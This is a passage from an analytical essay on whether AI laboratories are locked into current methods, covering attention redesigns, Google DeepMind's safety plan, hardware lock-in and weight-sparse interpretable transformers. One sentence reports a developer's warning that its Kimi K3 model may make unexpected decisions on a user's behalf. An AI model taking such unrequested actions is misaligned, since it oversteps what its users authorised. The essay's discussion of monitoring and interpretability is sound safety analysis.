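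Zhuang Liu and colleagues updated an old convolutional network, ResNet-50, with improvements that engineers had developed for transformers. ResNet-50 had originally named the main object in 76.1% of test photographs, 5.2 points below the 81.3% scored by a transformer of similar size. Training it by the transformers' recipe raised its score to 78.8%, which closed just over half of the gap. Modernising its parts then raised the score to about 82%, slightly above the transformer's.

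So a benchmark score reflects both a method and the effort people have put into it. In this case the neglected method was the older one, whereas in the usual account of a competency trap it is the newer one. Fishman and Hancox-Li point to a similar result in metric learning, which teaches networks to judge how alike two things are. Over a decade, researchers published many apparently better methods but made very little progress after accounting for the extra computing power. Researchers get much more credit for inventing a method than for retuning someone else's old one.

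Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that the only way to find out whether an alternative is better is to put similar time and energy into it. That is right in principle, but no laboratory could do it for every proposal. The experiment with ResNet-50 suggests a check that takes less work, which is to apply the favoured method's improvements to the neglected one and see how much of the gap closes. If much of it closes quickly, the original comparison was unfair. If little does, the alternative may still be good, but its supporters will have to find improvements that suit it.

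Convolutional networks recovered but did not regain their old position. Transformers worked for both text and images, so researchers in the two fields could share tools and read one another's papers. They have little reason to give up those benefits for a method that only matches the established one.

### From games to language, and from language to reasoning

The laboratories' largest change of direction was from games to language. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, became famous for AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. OpenAI spent years training agents to play the video game Dota 2, and the agents beat the reigning world champions in 2019. Both laboratories used reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, and many of their researchers expected it to lead to general intelligence.

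OpenAI published its first GPT language model in 2018, while the Dota project was still under way. Two years later it began selling access to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. DeepMind published its first very large language model, Gopher, in December 2021. Language models could do a far wider range of useful work than Dota agents, though no common test measures the gain, because a Dota agent cannot write.

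Game agents brought in hardly any revenue, so neither laboratory had a product to protect, unlike Polaroid, which had film. Much of what the laboratories had learned also remained useful. OpenAI later used the reinforcement learning algorithm from its Dota work as part of training language models to follow instructions.

The next change was much faster. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. On a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. By the end of February 2025, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had released their own reasoning models.

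Training on problems with checkable answers spread quickly because laboratories could add it as a new stage to the language models they already had, replacing very little. This stage has since become a major source of improvement. Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 model announcement, *Qwen3.5*, attributes most of the gains after initial training to a much larger range of reinforcement learning tasks.

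### Replacing most of the attention

Laboratories are now changing the transformer itself. In standard attention, a model compares each token (a word or part of a word) with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also has to store information about every earlier token while it writes, which takes a lot of memory when an AI agent works for hours on a large body of code.

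Linear attention avoids this by folding earlier text into a summary of fixed size, which the model updates with each new token. The computation per token then stays the same however long the text is. But the model can no longer look up individual earlier tokens, so it may lose details. Most developers who use linear attention therefore build hybrids, which keep some layers of full attention. Qwen3.5 has 45 linear layers and 15 full ones, according to Qwen, the Alibaba team that made it. A Qwen model a hundredth of that size has the same three-to-one ratio.

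Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.5 performs about as well as the earlier Qwen3-Max while producing text 8.6 times as fast with 32,000 tokens of context, and 19 times as fast with 256,000. Qwen3.5 is faster partly because it is smaller, with 397 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) compared with more than a trillion in Qwen3-Max. A fairer comparison is with an older Qwen model that uses 22 billion parameters for each token, against 17 billion in Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 was 3.5 times as fast as that model at the shorter length and 7.2 times as fast at the longer one. Other design changes also contributed, but the advantage grows with length, as one would expect if attention takes less computation.

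Other developers have made similar changes. In July 2026, Kimi introduced K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and reported that all the changes together made about 2.5 times better use of computing power than the previous generation (Kimi, 2026). Of its 93 layers, 69 are linear. The version released on 4 November 2026 kept those and made the other 24 more efficient, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Nvidia's Nemotron-H uses attention in only about 8% of its layers (*Delta-Matching*, 2026).

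The Chinese company MiniMax released a hybrid model early in 2025, then temporarily returned to full attention. Its M2 model, released later that year, used full attention in all 62 layers (Raschka, *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*). Sun, who led M2's initial training, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The hybrid had looked just as good in small tests and on the usual benchmarks, but at larger scale it was clearly weaker at problems that needed several steps of reasoning. The team devised a test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed, but could not tell whether the hybrid had other weaknesses.

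Sun also called the software for linear and sparse attention "much less mature". Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding errors, and existing methods for reusing earlier computation did not suit it. The conditions the essay describes closely match those for a competency trap, because the new design had to compete with one that had years of supporting software and also had to work with each new practice, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. But MiniMax also had direct evidence of worse results from the new design, so keeping full attention was sensible given what it knew. LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for running language models, called the decision pragmatic and expected the benefits of more efficient attention to emerge eventually.

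They emerged within a year. Kimi's developers wrote the missing software for reusing earlier computation with their form of linear attention. MiniMax itself adopted sparse attention, in which the model consults only selected parts of the earlier text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small selector that scores all the earlier text and picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens. The main attention then reads at most 2,048 tokens, even if the text is a million tokens long.

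In MiniMax's test on a model with 109 billion parameters, this approach matched full attention on benchmarks while needing 28.4 times less attention computation per token at a million tokens. The measured speed-up was smaller, at 14.2 times for reading text and 7.6 times for writing it. MiniMax chose the approach "to maximally reuse existing software and hardware infrastructure", so it got past its difficulty partly by picking an alternative that needed less new practice.

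Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) surveyed published model designs in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*. Hybrids made up none of the six designs from 2022 and 2023, nine of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026. They defined hybrids broadly, including models in which some layers see only recent text. They chose the models by hand, and the leading American laboratories publish little about their main products, so the survey cannot show how common hybrids are at those laboratories. All eleven high-performing open models they compared still had some way to look up individual earlier tokens.

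### What laboratories kept when they switched

| Change | From first strong result to wide use | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures to deep networks in speech | 2009 to 2012 | Recorded speech, hidden Markov models, language model, decoder | Gaussian mixtures and some sound processing |
| Phrase tables to neural translation | 2014 to 2016 | Translated texts | Phrase tables and the software that combined them |
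| Recurrent and convolutional networks to transformers | 2017 to 2022 | Data, chips, general training methods | The networks' internal designs |
| Game agents to language models | 2018 to 2022 | Neural networks, reinforcement learning algorithms | Simulated worlds as the main training ground |
| Language models to reasoning models | 2024 to 2025 | The trained language model | Very little |
| Full attention to hybrids | 2024 to 2026, still partial | Data, chips, some full-attention layers | Most full-attention layers in some models |

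Laboratories dropped methods they had practised for a decade or more, and in speech and translation they did so within about three years of the first strong results. Expertise in a method therefore does not by itself prevent a laboratory from leaving it. This record could suggest that laboratories are not trapped at all, but it is also consistent with Levitt and March, who expected a much better method to overcome the advantage of practice. Error reductions of 33% and 60% are large, and each company could measure them on its own product.

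Past switches only partly fit a second reading, that laboratories change methods only when the new one raises capability and lets them keep their chips, data and staff. Some switches involved new chips. Deep speech networks trained far faster on graphics chips than on the computer clusters that had suited the mixtures, and Google used a new kind of chip to run its translation network. Some staff skills also lost value. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe how deep learning reduced the need for specialists in fields such as computational linguistics. Existing data carried over in most of these cases, although the move from games to language needed a different kind.

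The evidence supports the requirement about capability much better, if capability includes doing the same work more cheaply. Every change in the table improved results or cut costs, or was expected to. Existing equipment seems to affect which improvement a laboratory chooses, as it did at MiniMax, more than whether the laboratory changes methods at all.

But the table lists only changes that happened, so its bias is the opposite of the one that comes from studying only failed companies. Methods that laboratories never took up are much harder to find. One is the spiking neural network, in which units respond only when their inputs change. Researchers have proposed it since the 1990s as a way to save energy, but Fishman and Hancox-Li report that it was never widely adopted, largely because it is poorly suited to ordinary computing hardware. The advantage some methods get from suiting the available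 chips is sometimes called the hardware lottery. Nobody knows whether spiking networks would have become competitive if researchers had had more practice with them.

The recent changes are also narrower than the early ones, staying within the present method or close to it. Reasoning models and hybrids still begin by learning to predict vast amounts of text, and since about 2020 no frontier laboratory has replaced that kind of training in its leading models. That could mean that nobody has found anything better, or that testing an alternative at full scale has become too expensive. The earlier switches don't show which explanation is right, because a speech group in 2009 could compete with the best systems without spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

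### Changes for the sake of understanding or control

None of these changes gave up capability to make a system easier to understand or control, and several increased capability but made systems harder to understand or control. An engineer could correct a bad translation by finding the entry in the phrase table that caused it, but a neural translator has no such entry. Fishman and Hancox-Li observe that removing hand-designed inputs also removes a stage at which people could see what information a model was using. Linear attention may make that information even harder to see, because it mixes earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size, whereas researchers can at least see which tokens an ordinary attention layer draws on.

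The developers explain these designs in terms of performance and cost. Sun writes that users care about quality, speed and price. Neither that essay nor the announcements of Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 give ease of understanding or control as a reason for the design. Kimi released K3 with a warning that it may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, because its training emphasised long and difficult tasks. It advised users who need firm limits to write them into the instructions.

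Reasoning models did bring one benefit of this kind, because a person can read the text a model writes as it works through a problem. But laboratories adopted the models because they gave better answers, and the text may not stay readable.

Laboratories do sometimes give up some usefulness for safety within the present method, for example when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests that it could fulfil. They may also have privately rejected designs that seemed hard to control, and outsiders would probably never hear of it. But this history contains no public example of a laboratory choosing a less capable method because people could understand it better. Such an example would be strong evidence against the worry that laboratories could be stuck with methods that are hard to align.

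MiniMax's experience suggests that understanding models better could make engineering cheaper, which would give laboratories a commercial reason to invest in it, although a weaker one than customer demand. The team tried to convert a partly trained full-attention model into one in which many layers saw only recent text. The conversion failed because some parts of the network had already learned to retrieve information from far back. Sun writes that keeping full attention in those parts could reduce the problem, but that finding them all was nearly impossible. Better interpretability tools might have made the conversion work.

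### The five questions

The new methods were much better in speech and translation, by measures the companies already used. In image recognition, however, the difference nearly disappeared once both methods had the same improvements. For the same reason, a poor score would be weak evidence against an inherently interpretable model that has had far less work than the present method.

People learned the new methods quickly when they could experiment on a small scale. Speech researchers could try many networks on TIMIT with little computing power, and making a reasoning model took only an extra stage of training. But small experiments can miss problems, as with MiniMax's first hybrid, whose main weakness appeared only in larger models.

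Buyers wanted what the new methods provided. Customers can notice fewer wrong words, better translations and cheaper processing of long documents, and a company can charge for these improvements or use them to attract users.

Neural networks survived in speech recognition for years as a supplement to the old system. Researchers later gained more experience with them in university groups and corporate laboratories that did not have to earn money from the first versions. Developers have gained experience with more recent designs through openly published models, which let others copy what works and write the missing software.

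Laboratories replaced their old speech and translation systems because training methods improved, chips got faster, and the new systems were much more accurate. None of these changes required a regulation or a crisis. Laboratories would not be under the same pressure to adopt a method whose main advantage is that people can understand or control it, unless it also worked better or cost less.

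## Google DeepMind's assumption that today's method will last

Every frontier laboratory still starts training its leading models by having them predict text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI that performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan's first assumption is that the current way of developing AI will remain dominant for the foreseeable future. Some of the reasons the paper gives for this assumption come close to describing a competency trap.

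### Why the plan starts from today's method

Shah and colleagues think such AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want protections that engineers could quickly add to existing systems. They acknowledge that other approaches to safety might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these would be ready in time, and they leave long-term foundational work out of the plan. In March's terms, they choose exploitation over exploration, which makes sense if time is short. But if most safety teams do the same, few people will be looking for a kind of AI that needs fewer such protections.

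The assumption could fail in two ways. If progress stalled, much of the plan would become irrelevant, but much of the danger would also go away. If a new method replaced the current one, the danger would remain and many of the protections might not apply to it. Google DeepMind writes that it would then have to "fundamentally reconsider our approach".

Shah and colleagues consider a stall in AI progress unlikely before 2030. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone use grew in the 1980s or solar power in the 2000s. Better algorithms had also halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Shah and colleagues found no technical obstacle that would clearly stop these trends, and they expect further growth to keep producing more capable models.

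### Why they expect no rival

Their fourth, fifth and sixth claims concern competing methods. The fourth is that the current approach has a head start in investment and skills. Companies have bought equipment for it and made commitments that are costly to change, and the cost of training a frontier model rose 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. It would be hard for a new approach to use that equipment as efficiently. Many people have also learned the relevant skills. Shah and colleagues cite 6.8 million enrolments in Coursera's AI courses in 2023, although an online course provides far less expertise than frontier laboratories compete for.

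The fifth claim is that investors and laboratories have less reason to fund alternatives while the current approach keeps improving. Alternatives are riskier and take longer to pay off, and switching could leave expensive equipment and trained staff without a use. March gave the first two of these reasons in 1991 to explain why organisations explore too little.

The sixth is that Shah and colleagues know of no alternative, even at an early stage, that comes close to competing with today's method. They admit this is not decisive, since science has often changed direction and they cannot know about all the work under way.

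The fourth and fifth claims would be just as true if a better method existed, because they explain why laboratories would neglect it. They also weaken the sixth, because if alternatives get little money and few staff, none will be mature, however good they are. Paul David accused his critics of similar reasoning when they inferred from the survival of QWERTY that no better keyboard was available. This doesn't weaken the plan's forecast, since a neglected good method is about as unlikely to take over by 2030 as a bad one. But the forecast gives no reason to think that the current approach is the best one.

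Shah and colleagues acknowledge one counterargument, that rising costs increase the reward for finding a cheaper method. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $19 billion in 2030. They still expect the current approach to attract the vast majority of research money. Even if they are wrong, rising costs would favour cheaper methods, which need not be easy to understand or control.

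### Four levels of lock-in

The plan defines the current approach broadly, as increasing computing power and data, using learning and search to turn them into capability, and inventing algorithms that do so more efficiently. The definition doesn't mention transformers or text, so a laboratory could give up transformers without breaking the plan's assumption. By the same definition, the move from game-playing agents to language models was not a change of method. As examples of what would break the assumption, Shah and colleagues name systems that make minimal use of learning and computer emulations of human brains.

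A laboratory could be stuck at any of four levels. One is gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks. It calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each of the network's numbers would reduce the error, adjusts them all accordingly, and repeats this many times.

| Level | What a change would involve | What would probably carry over | Safety work most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
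| Chips | Hardware with different strengths from today's graphics chips | Data and knowledge of training | Little, if the models stay the same |
| Gradient descent | People write the rules, or a program searches for them | Data, buildings and electricity supply | Methods that shape behaviour through training |
| Transformer | A different network that learns in the same way | Chips, data, much of the software and skill | Many interpretability tools |
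| Training recipe | Different data, tasks or rewards | Nearly everything | Methods that rely on how today's models learn |

Laboratories often change the training recipe, as they did when they added reasoning, and some developers have replaced most of the transformer's full-attention layers. But frontier models have always depended on gradient descent and on chips that suit it. If laboratories are locked in to anything, it is more likely to be gradient descent and these chips than a particular recipe or architecture.

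How much this assumption matters depends on the alternative method. Laboratories could still use gradient descent and ordinary chips to train a network that is easier for people to read, such as a weight-sparse model, and they have been fairly flexible about changes of this kind. A system with explicitly written aims might have to do without gradient descent for its most important parts, which is a kind of change no frontier laboratory has made.

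### Has AI research become narrower?

If success draws people away from alternatives, research should have become less varied as deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) took over. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this decline in variety in 1.84 million papers on the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020. They picked out the AI papers and used a program to sort the language of the abstracts into several hundred topics.

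They measured diversity in three ways. One measure considers how evenly the papers spread across topics, and another how different the topics are from each other. The third, the Rao-Stirling index, combines the two:

D = Σ p_i × p_j × d_ij

Here p_i and p_j are the shares of two topics, and d_ij is the distance between them, which is small if the same papers often discuss both. The sum runs over all pairs of different topics, counting each pair in both orders. With only two topics, equal shares and a distance of 1, the index is 0.5. If one topic grows to 90% of the papers, the index falls to 0.18. If the shares stay equal but the distance shrinks to 0.2, the index falls to 0.1.

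The first and third measures of diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. The second rose earlier and more smoothly. The results were broadly similar when Klinger and colleagues defined AI differently, used another program to find topics, or took the same number of papers from each year.

This is weaker evidence of narrowing than it may seem. The number of AI papers was growing so fast that 60% of those in the study appeared after 2018. Work on an unfashionable method could therefore have grown while its share shrank. The study's topics also include applications, so a new medical use of deep learning counts towards diversity even though it isn't an alternative to deep learning. The data also end more than two years before ChatGPT was released. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing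 that AI research has become narrower, but the study's main result was that diversity had stopped growing.

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with and without authors from companies. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers, the company research was less diverse on every measure. It concentrated on language, vision and computing infrastructure, and included less work on symbolic methods, in which programs manipulate explicit facts and rules. The difference was less clear when they compared 188 organisations and allowed for how much each had published. Only five of their 18 estimates reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, though all five suggested that companies' research was less diverse.

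Google and Microsoft were among the organisations with the narrowest research, but so were MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. That weakens the hope that leading universities will keep developing alternative methods.

### The hardware lottery

In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for the advantage a research idea gains from suiting existing chips and software. Klinger and colleagues summarise her argument with the history of deep learning. Researchers had many of its main ideas by the 1980s but had to wait until the 2010s for enough data and graphics chips, which were developed for video games. Once deep learning worked well on those chips, it attracted investment in more chips and data, which made it work even better.

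Lotfi and colleagues add two examples. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, neural networks did worse on the standard tests than support vector machines, which classify data by finding the widest gap between groups, so researchers reasonably switched. Neural translation existed by 1997 but became competitive only after computing power, data and training methods had improved enough.

Neural networks therefore went from losing the hardware lottery to winning it. This shows that a good method can survive long neglect, but its supporters had to persist for years and rely on chips that others had paid to develop. Chipmakers now deliberately design for neural networks, so suitable hardware may be less likely to exist already for a rival method.

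Besides the hardware disadvantage, somebody developing a rival to neural networks lacks ready-made software, has poor intuitions about what will work, and can expect less attention for the results, as Fishman and Hancox-Li point out.

In one of Fishman and Hancox-Li's examples, an easy switch wasn't enough to change the field's methods either. The branches of a biological neuron transform incoming signals before the cell adds them up, whereas an artificial neuron adds its inputs first. Engineers could often copy the biological arrangement by changing a single line of code, but few have done so. Fishman and Hancox-Li explain that researchers care about performance and have little interest in imitating biology for its own sake. Researchers could be just as indifferent to a method whose main attraction is that people can understand it.

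Tests also favour established methods. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, warn that benchmarks and particular types of model can reinforce each other. Lotfi and colleagues add that a new method has to recreate years of tuning before its scores mean much. They think safety is harder to test than coding, because coding tests have correct answers, while people have to agree on what "aligned" or "interpretable" means before they can score a model on it. They support their position with historical examples, which don't establish how large the disadvantage is. Still, a laboratory would find it hard to justify an expensive switch to a safer method without an accepted way of measuring the improvement.

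### How much of the investment would carry over

NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, about twice that of a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it, and the company expected total revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Customers use these chips both to train models and to run them.

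Such spending discourages a switch only to the extent that the new method couldn't use the equipment. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying large grids of numbers, which almost every kind of neural network requires. Another kind of network trained by gradient descent could probably use most of these chips. A system based on handwritten rules would benefit much less from them, although it could still use the buildings and electricity supply.

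Rapid growth also makes old equipment less important. If a company's spending doubles every year, each year's purchases equal all the earlier ones combined. The company could then switch half of its equipment to a different kind by changing one year's orders, if someone made the hardware it wanted. If spending levelled off, the existing chips would matter more. Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after the direct cost of what it sells, which also gives buyers a reason to want methods that need fewer chips.

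Computing power may matter less to the head start than the DeepMind plan suggests. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent growth in capability. Kaplan also reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to figures in the DeepMind plan, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so these models used less than five times as much computing power. If computing power had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4's release in 2023, they would have used 64 times as much. The comparison is rough because the fourfold trend describes the industry's largest training runs, not a typical model from one company.

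If Kaplan is right, the present method's main advantage is accumulated knowledge. A well-funded newcomer can buy chips, but would have to develop its own improvements or adapt existing ones. Some existing improvements do transfer. When researchers trained an old image-recognition network using the recipe for transformers, it closed about half of the performance gap with them. Nobody knows how much of the gap a more different method would close. Money would still help, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

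Kaplan's essay is mainly about slowing AI down. It discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that could favour one method. Pachocki suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan is interested in shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss.

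A method that does not predict text has no such score. Its developers would have to establish an equivalent, much as the designers of gas-cooled reactors had to deal with rules written for water-cooled ones. If the limits did not cover such a method, laboratories might adopt it to avoid them, even if it was harder to control.

### Did language models delay other work?

In June 2024 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards general AI by perhaps five to ten years. His reasons were that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their best research and that language models had absorbed attention and money that might have gone to other ideas.

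Nobody can check the estimate because it compares the real world with one in which researchers made different choices. Klinger and colleagues' results only partly fit the second reason. Diversity stopped growing in 2017, three years before GPT-3, so the boom in language models can't have caused the initial slowdown, although it may have prolonged it.

The strongest evidence against the claim that language models are a dead end comes from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test whether an AI system could solve unfamiliar problems. Language models had done badly on it, but in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, which Chollet himself called a breakthrough. The result made the claim much harder to defend, though it didn't show whether another approach would have reached the same score sooner with the same money. Defenders of language models can also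 point out that revenue from these models has paid for chips, software and training that researchers on other methods can use.

Outsiders cannot see how much laboratories spend on unfamiliar methods. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its computing power. A separate figure for research on alternatives to the present method would help test Chollet's complaint and the DeepMind plan's claim about incentives.

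### Safety tools built for transformers

Safety researchers have specialised too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. It reports that researchers have developed and tested the field's methods mostly on transformers that generate one token at a time.

Activation patching can become harder to interpret when a model's design changes. Researchers copy some internal values from one run of a model into another and see whether the answer changes. If it does, those values probably helped to produce the answer. But many recent transformers are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. A patch in one layer can change which experts the later layers use, which makes it hard to tell whether the answer changed because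 of the patched values themselves or because of the switch in experts. Some models have 256 experts or more in a layer, so there are also far more possible paths to search.

Larger changes create other problems. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, carries information forward in an internal state that it updates with each token. Researchers need to find out how the state stores information and how to trace causes from one update to the next. Diffusion language models produce several tokens at once and refine them in repeated steps. Many interpretability studies use the next word as a sign of what a model is doing, such as whether it is about to agree to a harmful request. This method doesn't carry over directly to diffusion models.

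But the field wouldn't have to start again. Researchers have adapted several techniques to Mamba and similar models, with mixed success. One is the steering vector, a pattern they add to a model's internal calculations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. The study of circuits, groups of connected parts that carry out a particular task, began with image networks that were not transformers. Much of the DeepMind plan would be affected even less by such a change, because it relies on monitoring what a system does, restricting its access, and using AI to help people judge its work.

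Qwen and Kimi moved about three-quarters of their attention layers to linear attention to gain speed and cut costs, despite the lack of mature tools for studying such layers. In theory, losing interpretability tools should make laboratories reluctant to leave the transformer, but the burden seems to fall mostly on safety researchers, who have to catch up after each change. For a laboratory that does give weight to safety, however, the lack of tools is a sensible reason for caution, because little would be known about how even a promising new method fails.

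### When AI does the research

AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate comes from an outside evaluation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers can't check most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

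Faster research could make it easier or harder for a laboratory to leave a familiar method. In the earlier example of methods A and B, B needed about a quarter as much practice as A already had. If a laboratory had worked on A for eight years at a steady pace, B would catch up after about two years. If AI doubled the speed of work on both methods, B would catch up in about one year. But if AI doubled only the speed of work on A, which it had learned from thousands of papers and programs, B would need nearly three years, because A would improve faster in the meantime.

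*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) makes both arguments about science in general. An AI system has no career to protect and no doctorate in a particular technique, and it can connect forgotten ideas with current problems. But if scientists use AI mainly to speed up existing lines of work, those lines become more productive and therefore harder to abandon. Mabrok thinks most current uses are of the second kind, but offers no experiment to support this. Lotfi and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers which found that AI tools increased individual scientists' output while narrowing the range of themes they studied collectively.

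Mabrok also considers the objection that AI systems learn from existing work and may only recombine it. Mabrok answers that existing work includes abandoned ideas and records of failure, which an AI system could use to look for alternatives. Researchers could test this within AI research by taking a model that has not seen a recent human-designed training method and asking it to invent one that is as good.

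AI may be more useful for developing an idea that people have already described than for finding a new one. GitHub's rapid rewrite of its Copilot software involved developing an existing idea, since the engineers knew exactly what they wanted. Even if so, AI could make a more controllable method easier to try, as long as somebody proposed one and a laboratory chose to use its AI to work on it.

### The five questions

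Shah and colleagues don't name another method that comes close to today's in capability, and they don't compare methods by how easy they are to understand or control. They therefore don't estimate how much safety a laboratory might gain by switching.

The time a laboratory needs to learn a new method depends on how fundamental the change is. A laboratory that switched to a different network architecture could keep its chips, its data and much of its staff's expertise. Replacing gradient descent would make far more of that expertise useless, and AI assistance might help least with methods on which little earlier work exists.

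In the plan, Shah and colleagues note that pay for labour makes up more than half of the world's economic output, so the potential income from AI that can do people's work is enormous. Buyers would pay for better control if it made such AI more reliable, but probably not for protection that mostly benefited other people.

A new method would need funders willing to wait while it was still uncompetitive. Lotfi and colleagues observe that governments and universities largely paid for the early development of the internet, GPS and semiconductors, whereas venture capital and large technology companies now drive AI development. They recommend long-term grants, and places to publish work that doesn't yet compete on benchmarks.

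Gradient descent is still the dominant training method. The DeepMind plan identifies the rising cost of training as one pressure that might change this, but Kaplan's figures suggest that better algorithms have been relieving that pressure.

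## Language models built to be understood

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues knew of no method that came close to competing with the current one. That November, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the most direct test so far of the trade-offs in building language models that are easier to understand. They trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero.

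In a dense network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. Most interpretability tools try to separate the concepts after training, but Gao and colleagues tried to keep them from mixing in the first place.

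### Training with mostly zeros

The models resemble GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and were trained on Python code. The main difference from usual training is that after each step adjusts the weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection), the program keeps only those furthest from zero in each grid of weights and sets the rest to zero. If a grid held 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 and the rule kept half, the last two would become zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later step moves it far enough from zero. The share of zeros rises gradually over the first half of training, because the models learn better if they start with few zeros. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

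Gao and colleagues next look for the part of the model that performs a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They treat the model as a network of nodes, where each node is a neuron or one of the channels that carry information between layers. For each task, an automatic search gives every node an on-off switch and adjusts the switches to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off stays at its average value, so it carries no information about the particular input. The nodes left on form the circuit, and the researchers measure its size by counting its edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect those nodes.

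One task is to close a string of text in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Several layers later, an attention channel uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The sign of the copied value determines which mark the model writes.

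When Gao and colleagues froze all nodes outside the circuit at their average values, the model still did the task almost perfectly. When they removed only the circuit, the model's performance collapsed.

A circuit for closing nested lists detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. If that description is right, a very long list should dilute the signal, and a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should inflate it. The full model made both of the predicted errors. Because nobody had seen these errors when they were predicted, they are much better evidence of understanding than a neat diagram. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

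### What readability costs

When sparse and dense models predicted text equally well, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. But a sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. At that rate, if a dense model cost $100 million to train, a sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion.

Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. When they enlarged a network without adding nonzero weights, it became both more capable and easier to read.

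The researchers have also explained very little of each model. They chose three tasks to study because the circuits looked simple, and spent roughly a day on each. The main parts of the string-closing circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so somebody might have found it without knowing the task in advance. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, plus 1,217 from components that the simplified description leaves out.

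leogao (2025), the first author's announcement of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, drew an obvious question from Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress. He asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Alignment depends on those circuits, and nobody has yet isolated one in a sparse model.

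### Is the cost inherent?

An appendix to the paper explains why today's chips account for much of the inefficiency. A graphics chip gets most of its speed from special units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered among zeros, so the chip can either multiply whole blocks on the fast units, where nearly all the work is wasted, or pick out the nonzero weights and multiply them on the slow ones.

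Gao and colleagues found that picking out the nonzero weights was more efficient than using the special units only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. If the work falls in proportion below that point, a model with 0.1% nonzero weights would run about ten times as fast as it does on the special units, but that would still leave a penalty of roughly 10 to 100 times.

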